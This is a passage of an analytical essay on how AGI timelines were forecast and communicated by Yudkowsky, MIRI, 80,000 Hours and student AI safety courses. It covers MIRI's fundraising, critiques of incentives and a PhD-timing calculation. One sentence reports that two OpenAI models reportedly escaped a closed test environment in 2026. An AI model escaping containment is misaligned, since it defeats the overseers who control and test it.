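The danger in Yudkowsky's argument is that it fits almost any imagined catastrophe. Someone can always say that nobody can rule the catastrophe out, that experts have been wrong before, and that agreement will come too late, so work should start now. A commenter on his essay who worked on AI applications made a similar complaint about his suggestion that the leading project might be far ahead of what outsiders could see. She wrote that this is always possible, and that "you can get Pascal's Mugged that way", meaning that someone can talk you into almost anything by citing a small chance of a large enough disaster. She found new research papers disappointing about as often as impressive, which she wouldn't expect if secret work were far ahead of published work.

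Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a related charge of unfalsifiability against a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. The charge still has some force against the 2017 essay, because if every sign short of AGI is disputable, a decade without clear warning signs is no evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong.

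In Russell's story, astronomers have already seen the spaceship, but in 2017 nobody had seen AGI coming in the same way. The essay gives many reasons to distrust confident predictions but hardly any for a particular probability. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as Karnofsky's conversations with researchers or the progress of AI itself. The argument about waiting has some weight if such a source supports a chance of, say, 1% a year, but without that evidence it would apply equally well to an alien invasion that nobody has detected.

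### Did gradual progress give warning after all?

Many people outside the field expected increasingly capable systems to alert the public well before AGI. Yudkowsky had considered this and imagined a flood of startling papers, after which even sober sceptics might suggest that AGI was 15 years away, and later perhaps ten, while others still objected that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. He warned that he had made up the details.

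AI systems now do both, and opinion moved well before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. The steep fall in Metaculus forecasts that Ord described implied about five years' notice. That is far more warning than people had in 1903 or 1942, and it counts against Yudkowsky's guess that people would know little more than they did in 2017 until very near the end. He was right that people would still not agree. The claim in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived is open to dispute, which it would hardly be if the signs were clear.

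ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the obvious candidate for an alarm. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people thought it had some of the characteristics of one, because public awareness rose and attention to AI safety followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have intended the release partly as a warning. He told *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted by the blog The Servitor, that OpenAI could have gone on building in private for five more years, but that the public would then have had no time to prepare. If so, ChatGPT was closer to Grace's idea of an alarm that somebody builds than to smoke under a door. But it came with no instructions on how to prepare, and millions of people responded by using it.

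In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the leading companies carried on. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date and, unlike the letter, didn't call for a specific action. Grace had suggested in 2021 that a famous scientist's warning would work more like an alarm than any technical milestone would, because someone else would be taking responsibility for the judgement. The statement surely made it less embarrassing to worry, but it didn't show that the signatories agreed about the danger. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed it, explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't think AI threatened human extinction.

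The alarm in September 2026 drew much more attention. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to superintelligence, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared this with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Several of Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

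Lichtenberg thought the timing explained more than the argument did. By then, at least 71% of respondents in polls opposed a local data centre, and 77% of Americans in one survey worried about electricity prices. He also raised a possible availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that any general panic would come by coincidence and rest on terrible reasoning, and resentment of electricity bills is close to what he meant. But coincidence was not the only factor. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter on pacing development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

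A cascade can still work as an alarm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, and that it gets people moving because they all hear it together. Anger about data centres may have helped in the way Grace described, by giving politicians a reason to act that didn't make them look frightened. But in September, the people calling for action did not agree on what to do. Sanders wanted a pause, a former Treasury minister in Britain wanted an international treaty, and a Labour MP wanted a ban on "out-of-control" models. Donors and students could not learn from any of this whether AGI was two years away or twenty.

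Yudkowsky had also warned that people who waited for an alarm would probably add less with their time or money, because the work is unlikely to be neglected once everyone agrees that the danger is near.

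## 2017–2022: MIRI moves its estimate earlier and critics question the motives

In April 2017, MIRI told supporters in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its researchers, on average, gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. The researchers disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still put "medium-to-high probability" on AGI not arriving by then. Six months later, their colleague Yudkowsky argued that hardly anyone could predict when AGI would arrive.

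MIRI gave four pieces of evidence for the change and said the list was far from exhaustive. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would draw in talented people. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab had made AGI their stated goal, and more researchers were willing to think about it. The groups working towards AGI looked more profitable. Lastly, AlphaGo had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest Go professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI's researchers were struck by how few obstacles existing techniques had met when DeepMind scaled them up, though they didn't see a great conceptual advance in AlphaGo. They therefore lowered their guess at how many breakthroughs AI still needed to match people in other areas.

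Three of the four points are about money and attention, which bring AGI closer only if the field is short of them. Someone who thought AGI needed fifty years of new ideas could have accepted all three points and hardly changed their estimate. AlphaGo is better evidence, and its win did surprise Yudkowsky, who had bet thousands of dollars that it would lose its match with the champion Lee Sedol.

MIRI gave no numbers. If its "medium-to-high" probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035 means 50% to 80%, the chance of AGI by then was 20% to 50%. A year earlier, Karnofsky had given at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, a lower bar than AGI, by 2036. MIRI's staff therefore probably thought early AGI more likely than their largest funder did, though "at least 10%" is also compatible with a similar estimate.

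### A bet on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced a bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date.

Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 in 2030, against $200 under the bet, and he would have repaid neither if the world had ended. On money alone, the bet was therefore a worse deal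 for him however likely he thought the catastrophe was, so his probability can't be inferred from his willingness to make it.

Yudkowsky didn't present the bet as a forecast either. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he said he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan had won all of his, so he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive. The bet, he wrote, "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He added that when he was joking about what to ask for, survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably request. That suggests he took an early catastrophe seriously, but $100 is too little to show how seriously. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan later reported that only one other person, Greg Colburn, had ever accepted the same kind of bet.

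### Three drives with almost nothing about time

MIRI's appeal that December made only one reference to when AGI might arrive, and it was conditional. MIRI (2017) wrote that if AGI carries a significant chance of causing a catastrophe "over the next few decades", people will have to respond under time pressure. The sentence appeared in an explanation of MIRI's long-term strategy, some way after the funding targets. MIRI referred donors to the fire-alarm essay and the April update for its new views on the strategic picture.

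The phrase "the next few decades" extends into at least the 2040s, so it agrees with the April estimate and is, if anything, milder. A donor who followed the link would have found the year 2035 and its caveat.

MIRI based the targets on its hiring plans. It wanted about ten new research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. It could carry out its plans for 2018 with $625,000 and its plans for both years with $850,000. With $1.25 million, it could hire about twice as fast. Donors had passed all three targets by 27 December. MIRI had also told long-standing supporters that its reserves were healthy, so this might be a better year than usual to consider giving to other projects, although it knew of none that it rated higher.

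The change in timeline also does not explain MIRI's fundraising very well. MIRI later described 2017 as an outlier, inflated by cryptocurrency gifts at the market's peak that December. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of contributions in 2017 and 23% in 2018, when the number of new donors fell by 27%.

For its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI (2018) set a target of $500,000 to cover the rest of the next year's ordinary budget, and another of $1.2 million for faster growth. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors. The appeal gave no date for AGI. It came closest to expressing urgency with the bracketed word "quickly!" in its description of the engineers MIRI hoped to hire, who would take seriously the problem of becoming less confused about alignment.

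A year later, MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million to enter 2020 with 15 to 18 months of reserves. It had hired eight researchers since 2017, with a ninth about to start, and expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. In this appeal MIRI gave no date for AGI, saying only that AGI developers would need certain concepts "down the road".

### The urgent language went to engineers

MIRI's message to prospective engineers was rather different. Days before the 2018 drive, Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described MIRI's new research, invited engineers to join and wrote that "haste is essential". He and his colleagues were quite uncertain about the deadline, but many of them were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. Many thought short timelines at least plausible, though there was significant disagreement inside MIRI.

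Soares's post conveyed urgency about timelines without giving a date, and it asked more of people than the donation drives did. Recruits had to move to Berkeley, and Soares warned that the work would be a terrible deal for anyone who only wanted a job. MIRI linked to the post from its fundraiser, so it wasn't hiding the alarm from donors, but it didn't use the alarm to ask them for money.

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private unless there was a specific reason to release it. He said that writing papers took time from research, and that staff had found they thought more freely in closed sessions, where they didn't have to worry about whether an idea was safe to publish. He also said that a theory good enough to make AI alignable might help people build AGI.

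One of MIRI's reasons for secrecy was that publishing its research might help people to build AGI. Soares argued that this danger was greater if timelines were long. If existing methods were already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's theoretical ideas would have no time to influence how anyone built it, and publishing them would do little harm. They could do damage only if other people had many years to develop them. Soares wasn't comfortable with publishing if it was safe only when timelines were short.

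He acknowledged that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and expected MIRI to bear the full consequences. He thought it could do so because a lack of money was limiting its work less than before.

Donors soon lost one of their few measures of progress. MIRI had been predicting how much it would achieve in each area of research, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then grading itself. For 2016, it predicted a 3 for error tolerance but gave itself a 1, and predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection (how an AI can reason about a smarter successor) but gave itself a 4. Its public work in 2018 fell short of the predictions in three of five categories and exceeded them in none. MIRI said that more of the research had been private than it expected, and that the grades were never meant to describe its progress as a whole. It then stopped making the predictions because it couldn't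 foresee what it would disclose.

So in December 2019 donors had to rely mostly on Soares's impressions. He told them that progress had been slower than expected, but that he felt less confused each week and expected exciting results "reasonably soon". A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about the project to keep it as their main work.

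Part of the reason was that Soares thought the research had moved too slowly, given his sense of how far off AGI might be. He described the field as "working under a deadline", but didn't say when the deadline was. MIRI could have used this claim to appeal for donations, but it held no formal fundraiser that winter. It told donors that gifts were still welcome and that it would make its case once its plans were firmer.

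### The AI Timelines Scam

By then, Jessica Taylor, who had been on MIRI's research team in 2017, had published *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), which accused people in the field of spreading short timelines for bad reasons. It begins with an unnamed organisation that supposedly believed AGI would probably come within 20 years. The organisation kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it. At least one reader guessed that she meant MIRI.

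Taylor argued that people who promise that AGI will arrive soon get more money, because a project is worth more if it is about to matter. She cited the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, but by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. The example shows that an unrealistic date does not necessarily deter funders, though it doesn't show that the project got the grant because of the date.

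Taylor's closest parallel was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent about $400 million trying to build AI with massively parallel logic programming. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department started its own large programme. Ten years later, the Japanese project had missed many of its goals. Taylor quoted a 1992 *New York Times* report in which some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the Japanese threat to get more money from the US government. She had heard a similar argument in conversations about AI risk, that others would build AGI soon and carelessly, so "we" must build it first and discuss our strategy in private.

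This is secondhand testimony from people the newspaper didn't name. It also concerns researchers who wanted to build AI faster, so it is a better parallel for a company racing its rivals than for a nonprofit that had stopped publishing partly for fear of speeding up AGI. But the account somewhat resembles the strategy in MIRI's 2017 appeal. MIRI thought a good outcome was most likely if a trustworthy project, with strong security and closed research, gained a lead in AGI and used it to end the period of danger. It didn't think any such project existed yet.

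Taylor's more recent evidence was the reception of Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. When he repeated on Twitter that deep learning couldn't reason, prominent researchers told him that everybody already knew this, that he should offer a solution, or that he should write for conferences and not for *The New Yorker*. In her view, these responses protect short timelines by making it harder to say that current methods won't lead to AGI. She added that someone respected in AI risk had discouraged her from publishing technical arguments about timelines, for fear that they would bring AGI closer.

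She meant that incentives distort people's beliefs without their noticing. She didn't think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and she wasn't certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

### Would the same argument work in reverse?

Several readers replied that incentives could also bias people towards long timelines. One told Taylor that she could have written an equally compelling essay about that bias, or in favour of almost anything else, and that listing a few incentives on one side doesn't show which way incentives push overall. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, had good reason to sound cautious. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks had all said publicly that AGI was a long way off. An AI professor could raise money by telling funders that AGI was remote and that narrower AI would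 transform the economy, without having to answer questions about catastrophe.

Taylor accepted that some pressures push people towards mainstream opinion, including long timelines, and said the model should include them too. She denied that she could have made the opposite case equally well, but she did not measure the pressure in either direction. Without such a measurement, a donor in 2019 had reason to be suspicious of everyone's dates, but not to move them all later.

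The Marcus example also turned out to be weaker evidence. LeCun, who had criticised Marcus, had said publicly that AGI was very far away, so he was not defending a near date. Zachary Lipton, another critic, wrote to Taylor that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was more sceptical of near AGI than Marcus was. She added a note to the post but still argued that the habit of demanding a solution favours short timelines, whatever the critics believe.

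Other readers objected to the word "scam" because a biased but honest belief is not fraud. The most useful suggestion was that people who won't reveal all their reasons could still publish a probability for each year and say roughly how much of it rests on the reasons they are withholding. Outsiders could then discount that share as they see fit, without learning how to build AGI.

Six years later, one commenter admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects and wrote that the technology's boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. That is a fair point against Taylor's claim that people were being duped, but it doesn't show that the incentives were harmless, because a biased forecaster can still be right.

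### The charge against MIRI's own texts

If MIRI had been using near dates to raise money, they should appear in its donation drives. MIRI wrote of "the next few decades" in a conditional sentence in its 2017 appeal, and wrote even less about timing in the next two. Its strongest language about timing is in a recruitment post and a report published without a fundraiser.

MIRI also published four reasons for moving its estimate, and anyone who read the news could check them. The material it kept private was mostly research. The April estimate doesn't match the position of Taylor's unnamed organisation very well either, since MIRI thought there was a medium-to-high chance of no AGI by 2035.

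Still, the public appeals are evidence against only part of the charge. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. More than four-fifths of the money came from two institutions whose staff could talk to MIRI directly, and public fundraising posts don't show anything MIRI told them privately. If the bias affected people's beliefs, as Taylor thought, even an appeal that reported those beliefs accurately would be biased.

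She was more accurate about MIRI's openness. MIRI gave a rough estimate for 2035 in the spring of 2017, then asked for money in 2018 and 2019 without updating it. It could have published a table of probabilities in a few lines, with a note on how much they depended on private reasons, without revealing any research.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. According to a reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he claimed that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is so hard and plausible plans are so lacking. He concluded, in the reply's summary, that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival by thinking of the work as helping humanity die with more dignity. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it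 from 50% to 67%, since each roughly doubles the odds.

All of this is about the chance of survival, which can be tiny whether AGI is five years away or forty, so readers could not infer a date for AGI from the post.

The publication date made many readers wonder whether Yudkowsky was serious. A colleague, who had checked his reply with Yudkowsky and Soares, explained that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. Soares was already pessimistic in 2014, when the *Financial Times* reported that he put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at only 5%. According to the colleague, Soares's estimate rose above 10% for a time after the Puerto Rico conference, then fell again. In its appeals in those years, MIRI wrote much more about its opportunities than about such odds.

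Yudkowsky also didn't speak for everyone at MIRI. About a year earlier, the same colleague had surveyed the staff about the chance of AI going badly wrong. Only five MIRI researchers answered, and they gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Readers were divided over whether the post made people want to join the field. The reply that summarised it objected that the phrase was demotivating and depressing, and other commenters agreed. One commenter, however, wrote that the post and a report on an unsolved alignment problem had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer expect the experts to do it.

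## 2015–2024: AI dates in 80,000 Hours' career advice

Until it reorganised around AGI in 2025, 80,000 Hours gave career advice on pandemics, nuclear weapons and other causes as well as AI, so its writers had to persuade readers that AI deserved years of their work more than the other causes did. Between 2016 and 2023 they mostly wrote of "the next few decades" or of the century, though a nearer date would have been an obvious way to persuade people.

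The first of these texts, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), announced a new profile of the problem. It reported that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence "sometime during this century", nearly the same phrase Soares had used in MIRI's appeal the year before. It argued that people should act now because almost nobody was doing the work and total funding was well under $10 million a year. This argument was consistent with superintelligence arriving as late as 2090.

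### Wiblin's 10%

Robert Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours, cited Müller and Bostrom's survey in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017). Of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, 29 had replied to the survey. More than half of the 29 gave a better than even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the less demanding of its two main meanings, by 2050, and a better than 10% chance by 2024.

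Wiblin answered the objection that it was too early to start by writing that surveys showed a chance of "perhaps around 10%" that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 20 years, and that it was worth starting now in case it did. His readers were better informed than MIRI's donors, who had been given timelines of 15 or 150 years without a probability for either.

His figure was also more cautious than the survey he cited, so he wasn't exaggerating. A straight line between the survey's two points puts the typical respondent's estimate at about a 15% chance by 2027 and 30% by 2037. He may have been allowing for the 71 scientists who didn't answer, or for other surveys.

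Wiblin's recommendation did not depend on the 10% figure. He argued that even if human-level AI were at least 50 years away, nobody knew how hard it would be to control. The solution might take a series of insights that had to come one after another, and the more of them researchers already had, the better their chance of finishing quickly once it became clear what AI would look like. This is preparation urgency, though Wiblin acknowledged that the work might well be premature if human-level AI were hundreds of years away.

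80,000 Hours ranked problems by three scores, and gave AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The date of AGI affected the ranking only indirectly, through an estimate that the risk of a serious AI catastrophe within 100 years was between 1% and 10%.

### The 2022 profile

Five years later, the summary of Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) no longer put numbers on timing. It said 80,000 Hours expected substantial progress in AI "in the next few decades", potentially to the point where machines outperform people at many or all tasks. The prominent number was now the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of control over the future), which Hilton put at around 10% within 100 years.

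Like Yudkowsky's odds of survival earlier that year, this figure doesn't include a date for AGI. The 10% could mean that AGI is certain to arrive within the century and has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, or that it has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does.

In the March 2023 revision, Hilton changed "we" to "I" and gave his own estimate of the risk as around 1%. He placed himself at the less worried end of the staff, whose answers to an internal survey ranged from 1% to 55%, with a median of 15%. The headline figure fell tenfold, largely because it was now one person's guess, but the wording about the next few decades did not change and AI remained a highest-priority problem.

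The full profile did discuss when transformative AI might come. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, written by an outsider with feedback from Hilton, says this discussion drew on reports and surveys that were hard to reconcile. The summary itself concluded that there seemed to be a "nontrivial chance" of transformative AI within 15 years, so people should start preparing. To show how fast AI was progressing, it cited a set of hard high-school mathematics problems. In August 2021, a team of forecasters had expected AI to take more than four years to get half of them right, but a model called Minerva did so in less than one. This was a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of test scores, but only weak evidence about when AGI would arrive.

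These phrases fit the better-known forecasts of the time. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky still gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, and put it at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He read the main expert survey as implying roughly 20% by 2036. A "nontrivial chance" within 15 years fairly describes 10% or 20%, and "the next few decades" extends roughly to his median.

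The wording became firmer in 2023, after GPT-4. In a newsletter reproduced with Hilton's revised summary, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours wrote that people would "likely" be able to build powerful AI systems in the coming decades. She was introducing an interview with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who by her account wasn't sure whether or when AI would transform the world. "Powerful AI systems" is a vaguer milestone than machines that outperform people at most tasks, so it's hard to tell how far her view had moved from "potentially".

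### Borrowed dates

In these profiles, 80,000 Hours published its own estimates of the risk and relied on other people for the dates. Its podcast worked in much the same way. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy discussed when transformative AI might arrive in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Katja Grace came on to talk about her survey of AI researchers and told listeners of 80,000 Hours to treat such guesses as only weak evidence. (The notes to her episode also mentioned that her organisation was hiring.)

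So there is no dated forecast by 80,000 Hours to compare with its advice. Wiblin was more cautious than the survey he cited, and Hilton's phrases fit the forecasts then in circulation, but neither comparison shows whether staff privately expected AGI much sooner. Staff had already answered an internal survey about the risk. Asking them about the date too, and publishing their answers, would have settled the question. It might also have shown that they had no shared view, since they disagreed widely about the risk.

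80,000 Hours took its AI dates from other people but still chose whom to rely on, as a dispute over one sentence shows. Its review of careers in software engineering said that many experts "now think" it reasonably likely that existing machine-learning methods could produce transformative AI. A reader invited to comment objected that "now" implied the share of experts who thought this was growing, and that there was no evidence of growth. A senior person at Anthropic replied that the share was growing meaningfully and wanted to keep the line. The author kept it, without a source.

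The author later defended the claim as a weak one, because it referred to many experts, not most. The nearest data were three surveys of machine-learning researchers, all from 2016 or later, which could not establish a change by themselves. The author had therefore relied on conversations with people in the field, admitted worrying about a selection bias towards short timelines, and thought a longer footnote would probably have been worthwhile. The critic thought the Anthropic employee was probably right about the trend, but objected that 80,000 Hours had taken the point on trust in career advice, and that a sample of AI safety researchers leaves out everyone who looked at the concern and rejected it.

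The critic had the stronger argument about the word "now". Someone choosing a career will reasonably treat a shift in expert opinion as news, and the person vouching for this shift worked at a company that was betting on the methods in question. The surveys don't refute the claim, because respondents were asked when HLMI would arrive, not whether current methods would be enough. But the surveys don't support it either. Another commenter noted that those of 2016, 2019 and 2022 had all put the 50% date at around 2060. The same commenter had the impression that people in effective altruism had moved towards earlier dates over those years. The author thought a shift of that size could be within the surveys' margin of error.

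A milder version of the complaint could be made about Wiblin's profile. He wrote of "a growing number of experts" and named Stephen Hawking, a physicist, as one of them. But he also gave the survey's response rate and directed readers to both an *MIT Technology Review* article arguing that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat and a reply to that article.

In July 2020, 80,000 Hours also released an interview in which Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute made a broader criticism. He thought AI was among the very best things to work on, but that the classic arguments for worrying about it had received too little scrutiny, even though they had already redirected millions of dollars and many careers.

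### What readers should do about the date

In 2017, Wiblin told readers that they might suit technical research if they could finish a PhD at a top-20 programme in computer science or a similar subject, even if they hadn't done one. For policy work he recommended a technical master's degree or a PhD, mainly for credibility, but warned that the PhD could be overkill. He advised people who were already qualified to go straight into AI strategy research, and those with no direct way in to take whichever job built their skills, contacts and reputation fastest while they waited for an opening.

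Advice to wait makes sense only if AGI is probably more than a few years away. Wiblin hedged this advice by suggesting that people apply for top government roles as soon as possible if they had something to fall back on.

Over the following years, 80,000 Hours gave more attention to engineering as a quicker route into AI safety. In November 2018 it released "PhD or programming?", a podcast episode about fast paths into the field for machine-learning engineers, whose guests included Catherine Olsson, who had started a PhD before becoming an engineer. Its *AI safety researcher career review* recommended engineering as a good alternative for people who didn't want to be research scientists. By 2023, *AI safety technical research* was basing its advice on readers' abilities rather than on a date for AGI. It told strong software engineers that they could apply for some research jobs "right now",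 and told people who could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD that doing one would put them on track to lead research.

### A five-year PhD

How much should the expected date of AGI matter to a student in 2018 who can join a safety team at once or spend five years on a PhD and join it better trained? A median of ten years fits the "short" timelines that Toner recalls from before ChatGPT. A median of thirty is a fair approximation of the "long" ones. Ord's essay for Forethought quotes her as saying that people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years.

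Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, that the student's work counts only if it comes before AGI, that a career lasts 40 years, and that the PhD years produce nothing useful. With a median wait of *M* years, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is *S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*M*). The PhD pays off if it multiplies the student's yearly output by more than

(1 − *S*(40)) / (*S*(5) − *S*(40)).

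| Median wait for AGI | Chance that AGI arrives during the PhD | Yearly output the PhD must lead to, if starting now gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69% | 3.2 |
| 10 years | 29% | 1.45 |
| 30 years | 11% | 1.22 |
| No AGI within the career | 0% | 1.14 |

If the median forecast for AGI moves from thirty years away to ten, a PhD must raise the student's output by 45% rather than 22% to be worthwhile. The difference matters, but a PhD that turns an assistant into someone who can lead a research team probably meets both thresholds, and one taken mainly for the credential may meet neither. The student would learn more by finding out what the training does for people like them than by settling whether AGI is ten or thirty years away. With a median of three years, the date matters more than these differences in training, because the PhD would have to triple the student's output, and few degrees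 do that.

The assumptions matter about as much as the date. PhD students do research too, and if theirs is half as useful as what they would have done in a job, the required improvements fall to 23% and 11%. If each of the first five years of work is worth two later ones, because the field is still tiny, the required improvements rise to 91% and 44%. Cotton-Barratt's argument that extra effort counts for less as more people join supports giving early years more weight. The table also assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, which puts a lot of probability on the next few years. A student with a ten-year median who thinks AGI is nearly impossible before 2023 has a better case for the PhD than the table shows.

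Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, later put the choice in similar terms in Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. He encouraged people to ask when their own impact would peak under different assumptions, rather than exactly when AGI would arrive. He thought people still had time to invest in a better position unless timelines were extremely short. The student in the example has an even chance of at least five working years after the PhD if the median is ten years away, and about a 79% chance if the median is thirty years away.

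## 2021–2026: Timelines in student groups, introductory courses and fellowships

Many students weighing a PhD against a job in AI safety first met forecasts of AGI in a reading group, and many of those groups took their syllabus from a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. In late 2020, the only regular AI safety event in Cambridge, England, was a discussion of a paper or blog post, and keen newcomers without the background often didn't come back. The researcher Richard Ngo offered to write a curriculum, and the local effective altruism group, EA Cambridge, built the online course around it.

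After a trial with ten leaders of other groups, EA Cambridge opened the course to the public in the summer of 2021. It expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. It accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators, who met in small groups for seven weekly discussions, with about two hours of reading before each. The 83 people who filled in the feedback form reported, on average, a 10% increase in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety, though people who disliked the course were probably less inclined to fill it in.

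In the first half of 2022, nine university groups ran the course, including those at Oxford, MIT, Harvard and Stanford. One organiser, advising others on how to fill places, suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to look more mainstream. The same organiser told colleagues that the danger might come in the next few decades or later in the century. Such publicity understated what the organisers believed, and a student who answered it could arrive without knowing that the course was about AGI.

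### A date derived from brains

In the version of the curriculum that ran until early 2023, Ngo assigned Holden Karnofsky's summary of an AI timelines forecast known as "biological anchors", which took up 30 of the first week's 75 minutes of required reading. He asked groups not to spend too much of their discussion on it, because most of the course "doesn't depend on strong claims about when AGI will arise", but he wanted participants to consider what evidence would change their expectations in either direction.

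Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy developed the method in 2020. It starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, as a guide to how large a neural network would have to be to do comparable work. Cotra then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a network, using several reference points, or anchors. The lowest was the computation that one brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She weighted the anchors to get a range of probabilities, then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much training methods would improve, and how much a developer would spend. AI of this kind becomes feasible in the year when a developer can afford the computation needed to train it.

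In an invented example, training needs 10³¹ operations, the richest developer can afford 10²⁵, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every five years. The developer could then afford the training after six tenfold increases, or 30 years. If the requirement were a hundred times smaller, the wait would fall to 20 years. With the original requirement but tenfold growth every three years, it would fall to 18.

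Ngo told participants that, by this method, such training would probably be feasible within four decades, that the estimate was highly uncertain, and that it roughly agreed with a 2017 survey of AI researchers. By then Cotra, the method's author, had moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). "Probably within four decades" was still true on her new estimate, but a student who took it as a median would have expected transformative AI about twenty years later than Cotra did.

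Columbia's effective altruism group (CUEA) wrote its own syllabus and called the first week "A Short What, Why, and When of AGI". The group required the same summary, explaining that timelines help to determine which work is most pressing. Karnofsky's overview of forecasts on Cold Takes was optional, as were the sceptical readings in the second week, which included a talk by Ben Garfinkel. Their criticism was aimed more at the general case for worrying about AI than at any date.

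### Newer courses and Toner's essay

By 2025, biological anchors had started to drop out of the required reading. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum (2025)*, the syllabus for a student fellowship, lists it as further reading for the third week. The required reading that week includes Epoch AI's data on trends, an essay on what a language model might be like in 2030, and two arguments that AI could speed up its own development.

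MIT's student group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), covers timelines immediately after an introduction to machine learning. The summer version of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) calls the unit "Trends & Timelines". The spring version had the same description but a title less explicit about dates, "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory". In *Week 1*, MAIA asks students to understand the main arguments for both acceleration and slowdown. The further reading includes a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025.

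The MIT unit relies partly on "time horizons", a measure from the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *CAIAC Papers Week 3*, pranmod01 (2025), a student in another reading group, recorded that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently, which would make models capable of month-long projects between 2027 and 2029. A model that manages one-hour tasks in early 2025 would need between seven and eight doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours. That would take until mid-2029 at the slower rate and the second half of 2027 at the faster one.

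METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is easier to test than biological anchors, because anyone can see within a year whether it has held. But METR tested mostly software tasks, and students still have to decide what length of task, at what reliability, would count as AGI.

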